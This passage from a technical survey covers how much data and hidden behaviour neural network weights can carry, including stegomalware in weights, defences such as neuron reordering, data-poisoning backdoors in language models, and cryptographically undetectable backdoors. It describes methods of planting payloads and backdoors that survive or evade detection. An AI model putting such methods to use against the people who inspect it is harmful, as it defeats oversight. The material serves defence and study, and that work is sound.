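Li and colleagues tested six watermarking schemes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, which they trained on small pictures in ten categories. To try to remove each watermark, they wrote a random message over the original, using a tenth of the training data and the owner's secret key. This damaged the watermarks more than fine-tuning or pruning did.

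The results give an estimate of how long a message must be to protect 1,024 bits of identifying information, with the extra bits used for error correction. Each percentage in the table is the largest total loss of performance, compared with an unmarked model, that the information must survive.

| Scheme | Where the owner reads the mark | 1% loss | 2% loss | 3% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums (the 2017 method) | Weights | 1,600 bits | 2,100 bits | 3,600 bits |
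| STDM | Weights | 3,900 bits | at least 8,192 bits | at least 8,192 bits |
| MTLSign | Values inside the network | 1,300 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,900 bits |
| Content | Answers to trigger inputs | 1,500 bits | 1,900 bits | 4,100 bits |
| Exponential weighting | Answers to trigger inputs | 1,800 bits | 2,800 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Frontier stitching | Answers to trigger inputs | 1,450 bits | 1,850 bits | 2,800 bits |

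The estimates depend on which attacks were tried, so the true requirements may be higher. Even at the lengths in the last column, every watermarking scheme except STDM reduced performance by less than half a percentage point.

STDM is a stealthier variant of the 2017 method, but slightly modifying the weights erased its message. Li and colleagues see this as a trade-off between stealth and capacity. If the trade-off holds more generally, a recipient may be able to destroy the hardest-to-find payloads with fairly small changes to the weights. The evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because it comes from two related schemes in one classifier.

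The ranking also depends on the attack. In the survey by Li, Wang and Barni, STDM, which two of them helped design, held more than the 2017 method (1,200 error-free bits in the smallest layer, compared with 1,024) and survived fine-tuning about as well. It did badly only when someone who had the key tried to remove the hidden bits. An ordinary recipient doesn't have the key, so the survey's measured capacities may understate how much would survive if that recipient tried to clean the model.

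The reader's effort also matters. When Li and colleagues read the mark 100 times with slightly different keys and took a majority vote, the 2017 method needed a length of 1,800 bits instead of 3,600 at a 3 per cent loss.

### Applying the theory to weights

Calculating Cachin's measure requires knowing the probability of every weights file that honest training could produce. These probabilities depend on the training data, the network design, the training settings and the random starting point, and nobody knows them for any large model. To estimate them, a warden would need many models trained honestly in the same way, but a downloaded model is only one sample.

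The warden can also look for irregularities within the file, as a detector does with the pixels of one image. Wang and Moulin assume that the values in a file are independent draws from one distribution, but a model's weights are not, because training adjusts them together. They call the assumption a simplifying approximation even for ordinary media, where they suggest applying it to blocks of data instead of individual values. It is unclear what the equivalent of a block would be in a neural network.

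The idea of a cover, the original object in which a message is hidden, also fits neural networks awkwardly. An image exists before anyone hides a message in it, so one can measure how far the altered image is from the original. Li, Wang and Barni point out that a network trained with a watermark may never have had an unmarked version. The sender is then limited by the loss of performance rather than by the distance from an original, and most capacity theorems for media do not use such a limit.

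In the simplest case, the recipient can repeat a processing step exactly, such as a fully recorded quantization. P_C then puts all its probability on a single file, so that step leaves no room for a payload.

Researchers have applied only part of the theory to weights. Li and colleagues describe their definition of watermark capacity as the first based on information theory, and measured it on one type of image classifier. STDM uses coding methods from media watermarking, but Li, Wang and Barni note that these methods have rarely been used in neural networks. Some related work concerns a model's answers instead of its weights. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), for example, uses Shannon's capacity theorem to analyse watermarks meant to carry over to a copy trained on those answers. It concludes that if a model returns only a label, the label uses the channel's whole capacity, so adding a watermark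 must cause errors.

No published work appears to calculate Cachin's divergence for trained weights, build a perfectly secure scheme for them or test whether they obey the square root law. Uchida and colleagues did compare how often each weight value occurred with and without a watermark. Two of their three kinds of key visibly changed this distribution, but the random key did not. A watermark made with the random key could still be detectable, because two files can contain the same values equally often but in different arrangements. They left the search for hidden messages in networks to future work.

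The missing experiment would repeat the image tests with models by hiding payloads of different sizes in networks of different sizes and measuring how easily detectors find them. If 10,000 bits proved safe in a model with a million weights, proportional growth would allow a billion bits (125 megabytes) in a model with 100 billion weights, while the square root law would allow only about 3.2 million bits (0.4 megabytes).

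## How much data a weight file can carry

Most measurements of how much data fits in a weight file don't test whether the data can be detected. They measure only how many bits can change before the model gets noticeably worse at its task, so a payload of the size they allow might still be easy to find. The square root law, by contrast, limits how much a sender can hide from a warden who is searching for a message.

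### Measurements on 32-bit models

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much data they could hide in ten types of model that sorted malicious programs into ten families. The smallest was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with 2,560 weights. One of the largest was InceptionV3, an image classifier with about 24 million. The researchers overwrote the lowest bit of every weight with data from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, then the lowest two bits, and so on, testing the model each time. They defined a model's capacity as the number of bits per weight they could overwrite before accuracy fell by 1 per cent.

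Across the ten models, 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight were expendable, but overwriting a few more made accuracy collapse. Four of the models were image classifiers that came with ready-made weights, and for these the range covers only the weights that the researchers retrained. In InceptionV3, 25 bits were expendable in each retrained weight and only 14 in each ready-made one. The ready-made weights still had room for 38 MB because there were ten times as many of them.

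The highest figure, 27 bits, belongs to a support vector machine, another simple classifier. A 32-bit weight has only 23 mantissa bits, so the overwriting also reached the lowest four exponent bits, which can change a weight by a factor of up to 32,768. Agrawal and colleagues were not surprised, because the usual way of training these classifiers relies on the fact that they need little precision. The task may also have been easy, since the logistic regression got 87 per cent of the programs right and InceptionV3, with thousands of times as many weights, got 90 per cent.

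Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, applied the same 1 per cent criterion to nine image classifiers with a harder task, recognising a thousand kinds of object. They found 18 to 24 expendable bits per weight. They wanted to save energy by storing smaller weights, so they replaced the low-order bits with zeros instead of data. The same experiment is useful for both saving energy and hiding data because it largely measures how much more precision the file format has than the model needs.

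In an earlier test of three networks, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* that models using many bits per weight inherently have a large capacity for hidden data. A bfloat16 weight has 16 fewer mantissa bits than a 32-bit weight, so a bfloat16 file lacks 16 of the 19 to 27 expendable bits.

Subtracting 16 bits from the old figures doesn't give the capacity of a modern language model. These studies mostly tested small classifiers, and results for the same design varied between experiments. For InceptionV3, the first study found 14 usable bits in each pretrained weight, while Mei and Stamp found 20 in each weight across the whole network. None of these studies measured bfloat16 or 4-bit files, and Agrawal and colleagues left smaller formats to further research. In a 4-bit file, each weight has only 16 possible values, so changing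 even the lowest bit moves the weight by a whole step.

### What the bits of a bfloat16 weight contain

Compression research gives more recent figures. To shrink a file without changing any weight, engineers measure the entropy, or unpredictability, of each part of a weight.

The exponent is highly predictable, as it was in the DeepSeek weights. It takes up 8 bits, but *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that its entropy is about 2.6 bits and that only about 40 of its 256 possible values ever occur. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.69 to 3.35 bits. *NeuralZip* also reports that the sign and mantissa are almost incompressible, with an entropy of close to 1 bit for the sign and about 6.97 bits for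 the 7-bit mantissa.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that random numbers from a bell curve, rounded to bfloat16, have 10.464 bits of entropy, of which 2.545 are in the exponent. The exponents are predictable because most of the numbers are of similar size. The mantissa is hard to predict because it gives a number's position between one power of two and the next, and all positions are almost equally common.

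High entropy means only that someone who looks at the values one at a time can't predict them, so the model may still need the digits.

### Counting bits

The simplest test for hidden data is to count how often each bit is 1. This can reveal unencrypted text and program code, which have uneven bit counts. But Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, point out that encryption makes a payload look like random noise. About half of its bits are then 1, as in the low-order bits of unmodified weights.

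The match isn't perfect. Small weights are more common than large ones, so within any range between consecutive powers of two, the lower half contains slightly more weights than the upper half. The highest mantissa bit separates these halves, so it is 0 more often than 1. The lowest mantissa bit separates much narrower neighbouring slices, which contain almost equal numbers of weights, so it is 0 and 1 almost equally often.

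With enough weights, even a tiny imbalance between ones and zeros could reveal hidden data. Suppose that in an honest model with 8 billion weights, the lowest bit is 1 in 49.99 per cent of them. Filling all of those bits with encrypted data would add about 800,000 ones, while chance variation is typically about 45,000. A verifier who knew the honest percentage would notice the difference. A 1 MB payload, however, would occupy only 8 million weights and add about 800 ones, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

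The verifier also needs a source other than the suspect file for the percentage expected in a file with no hidden data. That percentage could depend on the model's design, its training and any later conversion between formats.

Hidden data is much easier to detect in a 32-bit file converted from a bfloat16 model. The 16 lowest bits of every weight should be zero, so any nonzero bits there need an explanation.

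### A model with 8 billion weights

Suppose a verifier receives a bfloat16 language model with 8 billion weights. One bit per weight comes to 8 billion bits, or 1 GB, so the entropy figures translate directly into gigabytes:

| Part of the weight | Space on disk | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 GB | about 1 GB |
| Exponent | 8 GB | about 2.6 GB |
| Mantissa | 7 GB | about 7 GB |
| Total | 16 GB | about 10.6 GB |

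The highest exponent figure from Bravo and colleagues would give a total of about 11.3 GB. Real compression comes close to these values. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* shrank an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 from 16.06 GB to 11.23 GB while keeping its output bit-for-bit identical.

The 5.4 GB difference between the two totals is wasted space in the format, and it is a poor place to hide data. Arbitrary data in the exponents would produce values that unmodified weights rarely or never have, so a simple count of the values would reveal it. Many of the altered weights would also be far too large for the model to work.

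The other 10.6 GB is harder to check. Each bit per weight that the verifier cannot vouch for leaves 1 GB where a payload could sit, so the ceiling is 1 GB if only the lowest mantissa bit is in doubt and 3 GB if the lowest three are. A sender might not be able to use all of that space without harming the model. The 32-bit studies measured this harm, but it would have to be measured separately for a bfloat16 model.

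The total of 10.6 GB also depends on what the verifier knows. It comes from considering each value separately, but patterns among neighbouring weights make some values more predictable. Bravo and colleagues found that treating exponents in groups of four lowered their entropy by 0.02 to 0.43 bits per exponent.

### Searching for a payload

Steganalysis of weights usually means training a classifier on examples of clean and altered files. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, describe such classifiers, which they developed in 2024 and which detected data in the low-order bits when it took up as much as a quarter of the file. The classifiers also detected MaleficNet, a hiding method that was not among the training examples and that uses error correction, which adds redundant data so that a damaged payload remains readable. Gilkarov and Dubin concede that the training is complex and suits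 a particular kind of attack. They also say that an older detector by other researchers targeted the earliest hiding methods and may miss newer ones.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, also writing in 2025, state that no publicly available method detects malware in a model's weights. This is probably too strong, given the classifiers from 2024, but their pessimism has a sound basis, because it is harder to say what normal weights look like than what more familiar kinds of file normally look like. A classifier that recognises one unfamiliar method may fail on another, and a sender who has a copy of the classifier can keep changing the payload until it passes.

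A sender can also store data in the order of a model's neurons, the units that make up its layers, without changing the value of any weight. Wood and Stringer (2026) analysed this case in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, using Cachin's measure of detectability. They know of no reason why honest training would favour one order over another. If it favours none, and the sender uses a secret key, the payload is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, and no test of the order alone can find it. The slight loss of performance might still reveal the payload, but Wood and Stringer did not test this. They conclude that a defender cannot rely on detection.

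A recipient can also keep programs from extracting the payload. Some file formats let a model file run code when loaded, and this code could extract malware from the weights and start it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that the Safetensors format prevents this, although machine-learning software has had other flaws that could serve the same purpose.

### Comparing with a reference model

A verifier who has a trusted copy of the same model can detect any change by comparing the files bit by bit, because even the digits that look random then have one correct value. Wood and Stringer point out that this comparison would also immediately expose a change in the order of the neurons.

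If the suspect file contains the same weights in a different order, the verifier can match them to the originals, because each neuron in a large model has thousands of weights that make it easy to recognise. Matching is harder when the weights have also changed slightly. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies whether one can recover the original order of the neurons after someone has shuffled them and added noise.

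A trusted ancestor is less useful to a verifier than an exact copy, because fine-tuning can change every weight a little. The verifier then has to decide whether honest fine-tuning would have produced the differences.

### Rounding and noise

A recipient who has no reference can try to destroy any payload without first finding it. Gilkarov and Dubin call this "zero-trust disruption" because the recipient treats every file as suspect. Most files will be clean, so the disruption must do little harm to them.

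Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the 16 GB file to about 4 GB plus the scale factors, which is the most data that can survive. The recipient has to do the rounding, because a supplier who delivers a rounded file could have added a payload afterwards. Rounding usually reduces performance somewhat, and it can activate a backdoor designed to be triggered by rounding.

Rounding is not certain to destroy a payload. Gilkarov and Dubin say that it presumably defeats even payloads with error correction. But *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports that a small payload survived conversion to bfloat16, as well as pruning and brief fine-tuning, in tests on models with up to 7 billion weights.

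Adding random noise to the weights is simpler and destroys unprotected data in the lowest bits, but error correction defeats it. Gilkarov and Dubin used MaleficNet to hide samples of real malware in four image classifiers and a small Llama language model, then added noise of different strengths. The weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, barely affected the models or the payloads. Destroying the payloads in the image classifiers took noise a thousand times stronger, which left the classifiers guessing at random. Noise a hundredth as strong as that had already cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.8 per cent to 48.8 per cent.

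Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues had similar trouble removing payloads by pruning and retraining. They tested five sizes of ResNet with payloads of up to 10 KB. Deleting half the weights did almost no harm to the models and left the payloads readable. Deleting three quarters destroyed the payloads in the three largest models, but those models also lost more than a fifth of their accuracy. Retraining destroyed a payload in only one case, after 50 passes through the training data.

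### Reordering the neurons

Reordering can do far more damage to a payload because it moves weights without changing what the model calculates. In a simple network, each neuron in one layer produces a number, and the next layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds them up. The order of an addition doesn't affect the sum, so two neurons can swap places as long as their weights in both layers move with them. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, f is the function that each neuron applies, and P is a reordering, then for any input x

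W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

where Pᵀ puts the neurons back in their original order. A program that expects part of a payload at a particular place in the file will now find a different weight there. Error correction doesn't help much, because it can repair scattered damage but not a file in which almost everything has moved.

Two groups published this defence in 2025. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues destroyed every payload they tested in the ResNets, with no loss of accuracy. Their program restored the original order after each layer while the model was running, which made the model 26 to 48 per cent slower. Gilkarov and Dubin avoided this delay by rearranging the next layer's weights to match. Three of their four image classifiers kept exactly the same accuracy, and the fourth lost 0.002 points.

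Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues had considered that faster approach and thought it less safe, because an attacker's program could try several possible orders. Trying orders is hopeless for a layer of 1,000 neurons, where the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits, but it is a real concern where only a few units can be reordered.

Gilkarov and Dubin's method moved only about 60 per cent of the weights in the Llama model, so a sender who knew about the defence could hide data in the other 40 per cent. In September 2026, Wood and Stringer showed how to move all the weights. The earlier method rearranged units within separate parts of the model. Their method also rearranges the list of numbers that a language model passes from each layer to the next, and makes the matching change in every layer. This affects every table of weights, including the word embeddings, which are the lists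 of numbers that represent words.

They compared the two methods on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Each test used a small MaleficNet payload in one part of the model, and the table shows how often the payload became unreadable:

| Location of the payload | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0% | 100% |
| Attention layers | 77% | 100% |
| Other main layers | 100% | 100% |

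The 77 per cent figure shows a weakness in the theory behind the earlier method. Gilkarov and Dubin calculated that if each bit of a payload has at most a probability d of staying in place, a payload of L bits without error correction survives with a probability of at most d^L. Even if d is 0.99, a payload of 1,000 bits has at most about one chance in 23,000 of surviving.

But the formula assumes that the bits move independently. In TinyLlama's attention layers, the earlier method shuffled four large blocks of weights, and everything in a block moved together. A payload that fits in one block stays in place a quarter of the time, however many bits it has. Wood and Stringer avoid this by using only rearrangements that leave nothing in place.

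### What reordering costs

In exact arithmetic, reordering would change nothing. In practice it changes the order of the additions, which causes the same kind of small rounding differences as between ordinary runs of one model. Wood and Stringer measured the effect on next-word predictions for 500 sentences, with the models running in bfloat16. The divergence in the table is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after reordering, averaged over five random reorderings:

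| Model | Divergence | Same most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.0006 | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0018 | 98.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0029 | 97.1% |

For comparison, the mildest 8-bit quantization Wood and Stringer tried gave a divergence of 0.0021 for TinyLlama and 0.0010 for Mistral. Reordering is about as disruptive as a conversion that many users already accept. When they ran TinyLlama with 32-bit numbers instead, the divergence from reordering almost vanished and the most likely word was the same every time. These figures are for single predictions, so long answers will differ more often, though not necessarily for the worse.

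The defence has to fit the model's design. Wood and Stringer needed extra steps for GPT-OSS because their main method does not move some of its weights. Removing a payload stored in the order of the neurons also requires reordering in each place where the order could carry data. In a test on Mistral 7B, their full procedure erased a payload of this kind, a harmless animated image of about 0.7 MB.

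Future payloads may be harder to remove. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues expect someone could design one that does not depend on the order of the weights, although they think the simplest such designs would hold much less data.

Reordering also destroys useful information. The file no longer matches the publisher's hash, and according to *Find the Lady*, even watermarks designed to survive fine-tuning, pruning and quantization depend on the marked weights staying in their original places. A recipient should therefore check the file against any hash or reference model before reordering it, and keep the original. Reordering does not remove a backdoor, because it preserves all of the model's behaviour, including hidden behaviour.

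## How much hidden behaviour a model can hold

Researchers have measured how much information training can store in a model's weights, and it is far more than most hidden behaviours would need. Whether a behaviour can be hidden therefore depends more on whether the model can learn it and whether it shows up in tests than on storage capacity.

### Measuring what a model has learned

Memorization is hard to tell from skill when a model is trained on ordinary text. A model that completes "17 + 25 =" may have seen the answer in training or learned to add. Random data removes this ambiguity because it contains no pattern to learn. For this reason, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), drawing each token from a list of 2,048.

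It takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to specify one such token, so each sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained model assigns a sequence x the probability p(x), a compression program that uses the model can store x in −log₂ p(x) bits. The saving is the amount that the model has memorised:

m(x) = 704 + log₂ p(x)

A model that has learned nothing gives every sequence a probability of 2^(−704), so m(x) is zero. If a model instead gives each correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to store, so the model has memorised the other 640 bits.

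Morris and colleagues measured the total number of bits a model memorised, using larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. They estimated that models generally memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so training left most of the extra bits unused.

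### Why the estimates differ

Other studies have used different material. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) generated random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trained small models to memorise random labels.

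| Study | Material | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 in the larger experiments |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | about 0.79 |

Training length explains part of the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The studies also count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token in a sequence, while Song and Ye count only the label. This cannot fully explain Song and Ye's low figure, because Basareh and colleagues also count only the answer and got a higher one. Basareh and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 passes and tuned the training settings extensively, which probably raised their figure.

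Estimates of capacity also depend on which weights a study counts. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They suggest that language models may hold much more than earlier estimates implied. But their models also had a table with one such list for every token, and in the largest experiment this table contained 99 per cent of the weights. The memorised facts amounted to about 700,000 bits. Dividing this by the 4,617 weights outside the table would give about 150 bits per weight, which is impossible for a number stored in 32 bits or fewer. The figure is about 2.2 if all the weights are counted, and this is the relevant figure for someone who receives the model as a file, since the file includes the table.

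Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that roughly √N weights are enough to memorise N facts, but the same kind of counting limits how far that result applies. A million arbitrary yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so 1,000 weights would have to hold about 1,000 bits each.

All the measured figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because a better training method might store more. The only certain upper limit is the size of the file, which is 16 bits per weight in bfloat16. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that models "can and only can" store 2 bits per weight, but the later 3.6-bit result shows that this is not a general limit. The 2-bit figure is for facts that a model could use to answer questions, which may take more room than sequences it only memorises.

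### The capacity of an adapter

People often distribute a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence method to LoRA, a common type of adapter. On a base model with 2.2 million weights, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained the whole model. On two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, small adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

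An adapter's capacity depends on which layers it is attached to, as well as on its size. Among adapters with about 37,000 weights, those attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per weight, while those attached to the attention layers stored 2.03.

At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 20 million weights can hold 40 million bits, or 5 MB. At 3.4 bits it would hold 8.5 MB, and in bfloat16 it cannot hold more than the file's 40 MB. An English instruction of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, which take 48,000 bits at 8 bits each, without compression. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter could hold more than 800 such instructions, and one with 24,000 weights could hold one.

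This calculation assumes that the adapter stores nothing else. It also covers only the text of the instruction, and a model that has memorised an instruction will not necessarily follow it. Still, limited storage is unlikely to prevent someone from hiding a behaviour that takes a page or two to describe.

### Interference with other abilities

Hidden content shares a model's capacity with everything else the model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn general patterns. Adding a lot of hidden content to a full model is therefore likely to displace something it has already learned.

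Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much junk text crowds out useful facts by training models on a mix containing seven times as much junk as useful text. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Because the loss was greatest for rare facts, a benchmark of common knowledge might not reveal it.

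Small additions to a model can do very little damage to its performance. Some developers plant "fingerprints", secret prompts with unusual answers, so that they can recognise their own model later. Each one works like a small backdoor. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method noticeably harmed a model after 256 fingerprints, while a new method could add 24,576 without a significant drop in performance. The new method added almost a hundred times as many by choosing prompts and answers that disturbed the model less, so a shortage of storage can't have caused the earlier limit.

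### How few examples a planted behaviour needs

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study so far of poisoning, which means planting a behaviour through a model's training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models did not learn to do this from 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

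Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether the model learned the behaviour. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

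Larger models may learn fast enough to pick up a fixed number of poisoned documents even when those documents are mixed into more clean text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models need fewer presentations to memorise a random sequence, and that large ones can memorise it after just one.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. If the poisoned share of the data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger if the neuron cannot adapt to it, but only 10 times stronger if the neuron learns to detect it. This would make dilution a weaker defence, but it does not fully explain a constant number of documents, since the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share falls.

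The figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. Anthropic describes the gibberish backdoor as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor in how an AI agent with 4 billion weights calls outside tools. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and commonly took hold only with about 1,000 or more. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The higher threshold might reflect a more complex behaviour, but the model and the kind of training also differed.

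### Triggers that a model cannot learn

A behaviour can also be too hard to learn even if it takes little space to describe. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tried to plant two rules in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, the backdoor was meant to respond if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complex rule, it was meant to multiply all 16 numbers by secret numbers, add the results, and respond if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512.

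After training on 10,000 examples that should set off the backdoor, along with others that should not, the models applied the simple rule correctly to 86 to 94 per cent of new inputs. On the complex rule they scored 50 or 51 per cent, no better than guessing. They got 82 to 87 per cent of the training examples for that rule right, so they had memorised much of the training data without learning the rule. The 16 secret numbers take up only 160 bits, and models of this size can store billions of bits.

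Kaneko also proved that when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn any trigger rule the model can learn. The defender's main difficulty may be obtaining examples that set off the backdoor. The proof does not cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training.

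A backdoor can be easier to detect if the model learns its trigger imprecisely. When Kaneko used writing style as the trigger, the backdoor activated on 76 per cent of new inputs in that style but also on 18 per cent of inputs without it. If ordinary prompts activated it that often, a tester who tried 20 of them would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A fixed phrase is easier to learn precisely, and the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

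### Bits do not measure complexity or harm

The number of bits a model has memorised does not measure how complex or harmful its behaviour is. For example, a backdoor that makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests may need very little new information, because its weights may already contain the answers.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes new content from abilities that a model already has. In one experiment, researchers trained adapters to answer from tables of invented entries. Part of what the adapters learned was common to all the tables and made the model look up an entry. With only this part, the model had no table contents to read and made up an entry in 98 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added the stored contents of one table, the model returned that table's entries 99 per cent of the time. The model had to store the entries,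 but a few examples brought out most of an ability that it already had.

The training method affects which hidden behaviours a model can learn. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in training data and compared two methods. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct answer, stored 92 per cent of the information in the codes. Reinforcement learning, which only rewards the model's own correct answers, stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly.

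Yet reinforcement learning can change behaviour a great deal with very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to bring a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91 per cent on a test of school mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 208 bits, far too few to store the mathematics the test requires, so the model must already have had most of the skill.

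Skills can also become more compact as training methods improve, whereas unrelated facts cannot. For example, a founding year that could be any of about 500 years takes about 9 bits to store, whatever the model's design (Li 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). Across 100 models with public weights, Li found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could reproduce, although smaller models had been catching up with larger ones on reasoning tests. Capacity measured with random data is therefore a poor guide to how elaborate a hidden skill could be.

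No published study appears to have measured the most complex behaviour that a model of a given size can hide. Such a study would have to vary the complexity of the behaviour and the trigger separately, and check at each step whether the model's other abilities got worse and whether detectors flagged the model.

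## Backdoors proved to be undetectable

An attacker who can only add training examples is limited to rules that the model can learn from them. A supplier who runs the training has more freedom, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors a supplier can plant are undetectable. Like Cachin's bound for hidden messages, these proofs cover tests that nobody has invented yet. But each proof applies only to certain kinds of model or test, and most assume, without proof, that computers cannot solve certain problems quickly.

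### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two programs for producing a model. One, called Train, fits a model to data in the ordinary way. The other, called Backdoor, produces a model together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can change the model's answer by making a small change to the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish Backdoor's models from Train's.

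Suppose a test T answers 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored and 0 if it does not. If h is an honest model and h̃ a backdoored one, the test's advantage is

|Pr(T(h̃) = 1) − Pr(T(h) = 1)|

A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

Let n be the size of the problem, such as the number of values in each input. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every power c as n grows. For example, 1/2^n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not.

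A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can distinguish it from a model without the backdoor. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that can read all the weights. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so in either case the backdoor cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

These definitions are computational. The honest and backdoored models may differ a great deal, and a test with unlimited time might tell them apart by trying every possible key, but no practical test can. A statistical guarantee holds however much computing power the tester has. It depends on the total variation distance between P, the distribution of honest models, and Q, the distribution of backdoored ones:

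TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over every possible model x. No test can have an advantage greater than TV. If TV is 0.1, for example, a test that flags 5 per cent of honest models can flag at most 15 per cent of backdoored ones. A TV of zero corresponds to Cachin's perfect security.

These results depend on what counts as honest training. If nobody uses the procedure Train, it matters little that backdoored models look like its output. It may still be possible to remove an undetectable backdoor without finding it.

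### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results:

| Models covered | What the tester has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

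A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography would fail without them.

The query-only result uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with access to all the weights. Trigger inversion therefore fails against this backdoor. Seeing some backdoored inputs also doesn't help anyone create new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But they did not try to hide the signature check from someone who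 reads the weights, so a recipient might notice that the model contains something strange and still be unable to find out what triggers it.

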